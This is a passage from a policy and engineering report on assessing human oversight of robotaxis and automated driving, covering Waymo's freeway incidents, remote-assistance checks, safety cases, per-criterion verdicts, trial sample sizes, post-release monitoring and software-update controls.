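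A regulator can also make the decision. MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that on 11 November 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways under both the company's commercial and testing permits. Three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV called this an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). Waymo replied that nobody was injured and no car crashed.

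Waymo also paused freeway driving in its other markets. It had offered freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban*). Its cars continued to drive on ordinary streets. To return to California's freeways, the company must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

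Waymo's wider pause is good evidence that the company can exercise command, because no order required it to pause outside California. But ABC News reports that Waymo had already paused freeway trips in several cities in May to improve how its cars handle construction zones, and the DMV said that the new incursion happened despite earlier restrictions and corrective measures. This suggests that Waymo's grounds for resuming the trips were not good enough. Most companies can describe what would make them suspend a service, so an assessor learns more by asking what evidence they require before resuming it, who approves the decision, and whether that person can say no to the people responsible for growth.

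The freeway cases also show a limit of remote assistance. Waymo's agents respond when a car requests help, rather than monitoring the cars for mistakes. If a car wrongly treats a closed lane as open, that error won't trigger a request, so nobody may notice until the car is among the roadworkers. Reports of the incidents do not indicate whether these cars requested help. A company that lists such staff as humans on the loop under CR1.7 should explain who does the monitoring that the term implies.

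### Convenience or safety function

The companies say remote staff help the service run smoothly. Interiano writes that Aurora requires its lorries to stay safe if nobody responds to a request, for instance by pulling off the freeway. Zoox and Waymo make the same argument in response to concerns about delay. If they are right, slow or absent staff only delay passengers, and regulating their shifts or licences would not make the vehicles safer.

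The argument is persuasive for one car on a quiet road but fails for a fleet, because cars that each stopped cautiously still held up an ambulance. Staff also do work that no software has taken over. When a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, a remote agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. In Austin, a car that had stopped safely moved past children after a human answered its query wrongly. Staff whose mistakes can have this effect are part of the safety system, whatever the company calls them.

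Missy Cummings of George Mason University similarly argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the power cut shows a need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote operation. Markey's office points to a weakness in the promise to pull over, which relies on the car always being able to find its way to a safe place without advice.

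Some remote supervision tasks are only a convenience, such as checking whether a passenger has left the cabin dirty. A company can reasonably classify each task itself, provided it has to prove that the ones it calls harmless are harmless. It must do so by withholding the remote supervisor's answer, or giving a wrong one, and checking whether anyone is worse off. Until the company has run this test for a task, an assessor should treat the task as a safety function.

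### Checks for an assessor

**Peak load.** The assessor asks the company for a minute-by-minute record of requests, staff on duty and waiting times on the busiest day of the past year. The slowest 1% of responses matter more than the average. The company then runs a drill in which a simulated power cut makes hundreds of cars request help at once, while callers posing as police and firefighters ring the emergency line. In San Francisco, the queues for car requests and emergency calls both failed on the same evening, so the emergency line needs its own staff who can't be reassigned to car requests.

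The car and the remote agent must each be able to reject the other's plan. In a closed-track test of the car, the agent proposes a path, a soft target appears in it at the last moment, and the car should reject the path. The agent must be able to reject the car's plan, answer "I can't tell", or keep the car where it is, even when a passenger is complaining and a supervisor is monitoring the delay. The assessor should look for cases where agents did this and check how it affected their performance scores.

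To test how well remote agents can see a scene, testers put a school bus, a fire hose, a police officer's hand signals and a low obstacle in long grass in front of a car, by day, at night and in rain. The agents answer questions about the scene using their normal video feed, compressed as it would be on a crowded mobile network, and people standing beside the car answer the same questions. Any gap between the two groups' answers comes from the view or the tools, and more training won't close it.

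**Fatigue and habit.** Aurora's 12-hour shifts and May Mobility's break every 75 minutes can't both be based on the same evidence. The assessor can test a shift pattern by adding recorded requests with known answers to the queue and comparing accuracy in the first and last hours. Many of these requests should have answers that are rare in normal work, because an agent who has confirmed two hundred junctions in a row may wrongly confirm the next. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

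**Wrong advice.** If the invented fleet's agents get one answer in a thousand wrong, they give a wrong answer every hour. The company should know how often its agents are actually wrong on each type of question, and what the cars did after each wrong answer. For questions where a mistake could kill someone, the company could require two agents to agree before the car moves, although two people looking at the same poor picture may well make the same mistake. It is safer still if the car keeps checking its surroundings after it gets the answer and stops again if what it detects contradicts that answer.

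**Loss of the link.** According to the letters, a disconnected car will pull over or come to a safe state. Testers should cut the connection while the car is in a junction, in the fast lane, halfway through a path that an agent suggested, and during any remote driving. At 10 mph, a remotely driven car that detects the loss within half a second and brakes at 4 m/s² still travels almost five metres. Testers should then repeat the trial with many cars at once, in simulation if necessary, since twenty robotaxis may not fit at a kerb that has room for one. Somebody should also sit in the test car and try to call for help, because riders in Wuhan struggled to reach anyone.

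## Turning the evidence into a verdict and keeping it valid

The tests described so far produce results as different as reaction times, interview answers and a list of places where a car stopped. The UN requirements of June 2026 require manufacturers to connect such results in a *safety case*. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's analysis of the draft requirements, describes this as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence intended to show that the system is free from unreasonable risk. A claim is a statement that could be false, evidence is what somebody observed, and an argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim.

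The draft sets no numerical performance limits. For example, it requires "immediate feedback" when a user tries to switch on a feature, but doesn't specify how many seconds count as immediate, so the manufacturer has to choose a figure and defend it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US industry group, fairly objected that manufacturers must cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations without knowing how many are enough. Official guidance should help, but governments won't vote on it before March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

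### One claim written out

One example is the claim that a passenger riding alone can stop a robotaxi safely without a network connection or anyone's permission. The argument is that the claim holds if the passenger finds the control, the control works without outside help, and the car chooses a safe place to stop.

| Part of the claim | Evidence for it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers find the control | 60 new riders in a row, including disabled riders, find it within ten seconds | A rider presses the call button and thinks the car will stop |
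| It works without outside help | The car begins to stop in every trial with its antennas disconnected | The control only places a call, or the car waits for an agent |
| The car stops in a safe place | Testers compare each stop with the best place they had written down beforehand | The car stops in a live lane with a lay-by in reach, or moves after hitting someone |

John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon University distinguish three ways to defeat such an argument: showing that the claim is false, that the evidence is unreliable, or that the evidence is sound but doesn't support the claim. A rider who can't stop the car shows that the claim is false. If the supposedly new riders turn out to be employees, the evidence is unreliable. If every trial took place in daylight on an empty track, the results may be accurate but don't support a claim about a motorway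 at night. This last problem is the easiest to overlook because nothing in the results looks wrong.

The assessor should write the right-hand column before testing starts, because people who expect a system to be safe tend to look for confirmation. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway.

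### Why scores should not be averaged

Suppose a car scores 9 out of 10 on ten of the eleven criteria and 0 on the stop control. Its average of 8.2 looks good, but its passengers can't get out. Averaging assumes that a high score on one criterion makes up for a low score on another, but well-trained support staff can't make up for a failed stop control if the rider's call doesn't reach them.

Even when two safeguards cover the same danger, averaging them gives the wrong answer. If a stop button and a remote stop each fail in 5% of cases, and the failures are independent, both fail together in 0.25% of cases. If both need the same mobile network, they may fail together almost every time either one does. The assessor has to find out which situation applies.

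Stettinger, Weissensteiner and Khastgir (2024), in *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High-Risk AI-Based Systems*, call the seven EU requirements "equally important" and mutually supportive. This is a reason not to let success on one requirement excuse failure on another. It is a weaker reason for a manufacturer to give the requirements equal weights in a total score.

### A rule for each criterion

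Neither ALTAI nor the UN rules contain pass marks for the eleven criteria, so those in the table are proposals. Where the table refers to a limit, the assessor should set the figure before seeing any results.

| Criterion | Pass | Conditional | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| CR1.1 Effects on people | The file covers the car's decisions and everyone they affect | One group is missing, but the tests covered it | The file omits people outside the car |
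| CR1.2 Human or machine | Few people are wrong about who is driving or speaking | Mistakes exceed the limit only where they are harmless | Many drivers wrongly think the software is responsible |
| CR1.3 Overreliance | Assisted drivers miss hardly more hazards than unassisted ones, even after a month | The first-day result is good and the later one is pending | The excess is above the limit, or nobody tested drivers |
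| CR1.4 Other interference | Passengers' choices prevail, or the log gives a good reason | Some reasons are missing | The company diverts trips without telling passengers |
| CR1.5 Simulated contact | The voice doesn't increase overreliance | The effect is unknown, and the voice stays off in Level 2 driving | The voice increases overreliance |
| CR1.6 Attachment, manipulation | Tests find no pleading and no hidden sponsorship | Data on children's use are missing, and the assistant is off for them | The assistant pleads or secretly favours sponsors |
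| CR1.7 Kind of oversight | Each named overseer has the information, authority, ability and time to act | The role works, but the file misnames it | The named overseer can't act in time |
| CR1.8 Training | Overseers still perform well months later | They passed once, and a retest has a date | They only received instructions |
| CR1.9 Detection and response | Staff find planted faults and act within the limit | They act too slowly for the whole fleet, so fewer cars run | The company relies on outsiders to notice |
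| CR1.10 Stop control | It works for every group tested, without a network | It fails only on roads that the cars can avoid | It needs permission or only places a call |
| CR1.11 Control of change | Relevant updates trigger new tests before release | Tests are behind, so updates wait | The company can't say which version a car runs |

The overall verdict is the worst of the eleven individual verdicts. This would be too harsh if every small defect counted as a failure, so there is also a conditional verdict. It must include a restriction that makes the car acceptable today, a deadline for the missing evidence, and the name of the person who may lift the restriction. If the evidence isn't provided by the deadline, the verdict becomes a fail. Otherwise a manufacturer could keep a conditional verdict for years by promising another study.

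### Who should judge

ALTAI leaves the judging to the organisation that built or uses the system. McCormack and Bendechache report similar criticism of the draft AI Act, which some said lacked assessment criteria and left businesses to assess themselves. For vehicles, the UN texts add an outside review of the safety case. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a type approval authority does this review under the 1958 Agreement, and a designated assessor may do it under the 1998 Agreement.

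The United States does not require such approval before sale, because manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Sidley thinks the country will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and remote assistance, and is taking comments until July 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs).

The draft also requires an independent review. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation points out that the draft doesn't specify whether the reviewer must come from outside the company, what qualifications they need, or who is responsible if they approve an unsafe system. The group wants to allow reviewers from a separate part of the same company. It argues that outsiders would have trouble getting proprietary information, and that no country yet has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in such depth.

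Internal review can work for braking software, because an engineer in another department can rerun the test. It is less suitable for human oversight, where the results depend heavily on who takes part, what they are told beforehand and what counts as a mistake. The manufacturer could reasonably write the case, while an outside specialist in human behaviour chooses the test situations and counts the failures, and the authority makes the decision. Firefighters, disabled riders and remote staff should help write the list of possible defeaters, since they know about problems engineers may not think of.

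Even a willing authority may lack instructions on how to assess a system. A British paper from September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, found that some requirements in draft Regulation 185 have no matching assessment provision. A UN workshop on putting the rules into practice is collecting such questions. It first met in October 2026 and runs until November 2028.

### How many trials are enough

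If a control fails with probability *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a voice assistant or a stop control works in all 60 trials, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 5%, but not that it is zero. With a true failure rate of 5%, the chance of 60 trials without a failure is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure is 3/*n*. In a fleet with 100,000 rides a week where one rider in 1,000 tries to stop early, a 5% failure rate would leave five people a week unable to do so.

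A plan can also allow for a failure or two, at the price of more trials.

| To show a failure rate below | With no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 trials | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |

The zero-failure plan needs the fewest trials but often rejects good designs. A control with a true failure rate of 1 in 200 meets the 1% limit but has only a 22% chance of passing 299 trials without a failure. A manufacturer that expects an occasional failure should decide before testing to use a larger plan that allows some failures.

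The assessor also has to know about every trial, including abandoned ones. Suppose a control fails in 5% of uses and a company tests it in batches of 60. Each batch has a 4.6% chance of showing no failures, so after 15 batches the company has about an even chance of having at least one failure-free batch to present. If engineers repair the control after a failure, the count has to restart. Sixty presses by one tester may count as 60 trials of the button's wiring, but not as 60 trials of whether passengers can find it.

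For overreliance, suppose the assessor allows assisted drivers to miss up to 5 percentage points more hazards than unassisted ones. The invented trial with 40 drivers in each group gave an interval from 8 to 41 points, so the car fails because the whole interval is above the limit. An interval from −15 to 25 would be inconclusive, and the assessor shouldn't count it as a pass just because the trial found no significant difference.

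Passing takes many more drivers. If both groups miss 5% of hazards, each needs about 146 drivers for the interval to stay below 5 points. Random variation can push the interval higher, so an 80% chance of passing takes about 300 drivers per group. A smaller trial can't support the claim, though few manufacturers will want to pay for one this large.

### Noticing harm after release

No affordable trial finds a fault that appears once in 10,000 hours of driving. But 3,000 cars that each drive 15 hours a day will together encounter it four or five times daily. If the company notices on the first day, it can limit the harm to a few cases. If it takes two weeks, the fault will have occurred about 63 times. CR1.9 therefore concerns how quickly somebody notices a problem, finds its cause and withdraws the function.

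An assessor can test a manufacturer's monitoring by planting recordings of known faults among the ordinary data and timing the response. Some of the recordings should show problems without a crash, such as a rider pressing "pull over" four times. Monitoring can miss even a fatal collision for two weeks, as happened with the San Antonio crash.

An ordinary crash recorder stores what the car did, such as its speed and braking. The UN rules add a data storage system for automated driving, which records whether the software was driving. Recommendations summarised by GlobalAutoRegs list time-stamped entries for switching features on and off, leaving the operational design domain and fallback responses, along with continuous data around events such as collisions. According to Sidley, the draft rules also require standard formats, an electronic interface for reading the data, and protection against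 manipulation.

Suppose a log shows a takeover request at 14:03:10.0, the user's hand turning the wheel at 14:03:12.4, deactivation at 14:03:12.5 and a collision at 14:03:13.1. The software was driving until 0.6 seconds before impact, which left the user little time to avoid the collision after taking over, yet the manufacturer could truthfully state that the system was off at impact. The log doesn't show whether the user had seen the obstacle, so the assessor should ask for gaze data recorded on the same clock. For robotaxis, the company also has to keep a record of what the remote agent saw and answered.

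The Cruise crash is a reason to keep recording after the car's first stop. The open questions in another British paper of September 2026 included recording and reporting after a car has reached its mitigated risk condition (GlobalAutoRegs).

Regulation 171 includes the manufacturer's monitoring after sale in the assessment. In the regulation's original text, UNECE defines a safety-critical occurrence as a collision with the system in "on" mode in which someone needs medical assistance or the car's airbags or similar protection deploy. Stand-by counts as "on", so the definition covers such a collision when the system was on stand-by and the driver wrongly thought it was steering. Read literally, the definition excludes a crash in which the driver switched the system off one second before impact.

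The US crash-reporting order has the opposite strengths. As amended in June 2025, it covers serious crashes if a Level 2 or automated driving system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. This includes crashes where the system switched off at the last second, but not those where it had been in stand-by for the full minute before impact. Companies have five days to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, involved a pedestrian or cyclist, or set off an airbag. They must also report less serious crashes involving automated driving systems if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, but not less serious Level 2 crashes.

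The order has other gaps. Companies don't have to report miles driven, so nobody can work out crash rates from the reports alone. The reporting deadline starts only when the company learns of the crash. The reports don't show whether a Level 2 driver was supervising. Above all, the order covers only crashes, so it misses the car that passed the school bus in Austin and the taxis that delayed an ambulance in San Francisco, although both cases revealed failures of oversight.

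The UN rules go further because the draft guidance also covers driving outside the operational design domain and failures to reach a safe state. But according to GlobalAutoRegs, its drafters removed the choice of stopping place from a passage on such failures in July 2026 and left the issue for later. A car that stops in a dangerous place may therefore not count as having failed to reach a safe state.

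The Alliance for Automotive Innovation thinks the draft UN thresholds are already too broad and would prefer the US ones. "Medical attention" could include getting a bandage at a pharmacy, and a car may need towing after minor damage to a sensor. The objection about trivial injuries is reasonable, but the severity of an injury is a poor guide to whether a person had control. For oversight, it would be more useful to have a brief report of every ignored takeover request than detailed reports of dented bumpers.

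Regulators are also looking for warning signs that precede crashes. A European Commission paper of October 2026 tested two on American recordings that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 for separating crashes from normal driving, meaning it would rank a random crash as riskier than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832 (GlobalAutoRegs). Neither measure detects poor oversight, but a company could look for that by tracking unanswered takeover requests and riders' repeated stop requests and abandoned support calls.

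### When an update cancels the verdict

CR1.11 calls for controls that match a system's self-learning or autonomous nature. Since few cars rewrite their own driving software on the road, these controls should focus on the more common process, in which the company collects data from its fleet, retrains the software and sends out a new version.

Regulation 171 provides for an identification number for the software relevant to the approval. An assessor can compare the number in the file with the number in a car. But UNECE lets the manufacturer define the number. Changes outside that software, such as a new advertising name or fewer support staff, may also leave it unchanged. The UN drafting group still lists thresholds for system updates as future work (GlobalAutoRegs). Until it sets them, an assessor could use the following triggers.

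| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Security patch with no effect on driving or displays | Automated checks that behaviour is unchanged |
| Higher speed, new roads or worse weather | Overreliance, handover, stopping places |
| New icons, warnings or attention limits | Who people think is driving, driver monitoring |
| New abilities for the voice assistant | What it says about itself, attachment, stop commands |
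| Retrained driving software | Staged failures, stops, wrong advice from remote staff |
| Level 2 function becomes Level 3 | All eleven criteria |
| Fewer agents per car, new shifts or a new centre | Peak load, training, emergency calls |

A verdict is hardest to keep valid when software is retrained. In a system built from separate parts, engineers can often limit new tests to the part they changed. But some newer systems use a single AI model for everything from perception to decisions. Japan has warned the drafting group that with such *end-to-end* systems it is hard to see how a decision was made, to reproduce it or to find the cause of an accident (GlobalAutoRegs). Retraining one to handle roundabouts could also change how it behaves near a stopped lorry, so engineers can't test only roundabouts.

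Manufacturers object that full approval for every small change would delay improvements, including safety fixes. The Netherlands has proposed that regulators should audit how a company manages its data, training and testing of AI, partly to avoid a new approval for each model update. Such audits could work for driving performance, which a company can check in simulation overnight, but they can't show how owners respond to the new version. A better system may make owners less attentive. A sensible compromise is to release urgent fixes at once, follow them with tests on drivers, and have every verdict expire after perhaps a year. Expiry would also ensure that the car is reassessed if many small updates, none of which triggered a test, have together changed it substantially.

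### Whether crash figures should replace the oversight criteria

Assessing human oversight may matter little if the cars crash less. In November 2026, Fortune reported Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, in which its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been over the same distance. If that is right, an assessor who keeps such cars off the road because of a badly labelled button may cause more injuries than the button could. Oversight tests also measure safety only indirectly, whereas crashes are what people want to avoid. And the Level 2 evidence suggests that human supervisors are often a weak safeguard.

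This is a serious argument, and a difference of 82% over such a distance is too large to be due to chance. An earlier study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, which used insurance claims over 25 million miles, also found large reductions. Anyone who argues that driverless taxis need a person at the wheel to be safe has to explain these results.

The figures are weaker evidence about rare events. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in 2016 that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more often than American drivers. Waymo's cars have driven about that distance, so even a record with no deaths would barely be enough to show this. Events like the Wuhan stoppage are rarer still, and one can affect a hundred cars at once. Waymo's cars also drove those miles with many versions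 of the software, so the average can hide a problem in the latest one.

Waymo also did the analysis itself. Outsiders can check many of the crashes against the reports to NHTSA, but Waymo supplies the mileage and chose the human drivers for the comparison. That is a reason for someone else to repeat the calculation with other reasonable comparisons, and for regulators to require mileage from every company, though it isn't evidence of bias. The result doesn't apply to other companies, or to Level 2 cars, where the outcome depends on the driver as well as the software.

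Crash figures also leave out the value of having control over one's own journey. The ride that ended on the Wuhan expressway would count as a safe trip in those figures, and so would one that the company ended before the passenger's destination. People accept less control when somebody who can act is within reach, as on trains and aeroplanes. A train has an alarm, and an aeroplane has a crew who can respond to a sick passenger.

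The weight given to crash records should depend on what each criterion is for. CR1.3 is mainly meant to prevent crashes, so if a Level 2 system had a large, independently checked record of fewer injuries with ordinary owners at the wheel, that should count for more than a simulator test in which they reacted slowly. Crash records cannot show whether a system meets CR1.2, CR1.9 or CR1.10, which concern whether people know whom they are dealing with, whether anyone notices harm and whether a passenger can get out. But if a control would cause more injuries than it prevents, as an emergency brake pedal in the back seat might on a motorway, assessors should go by the crash figures.
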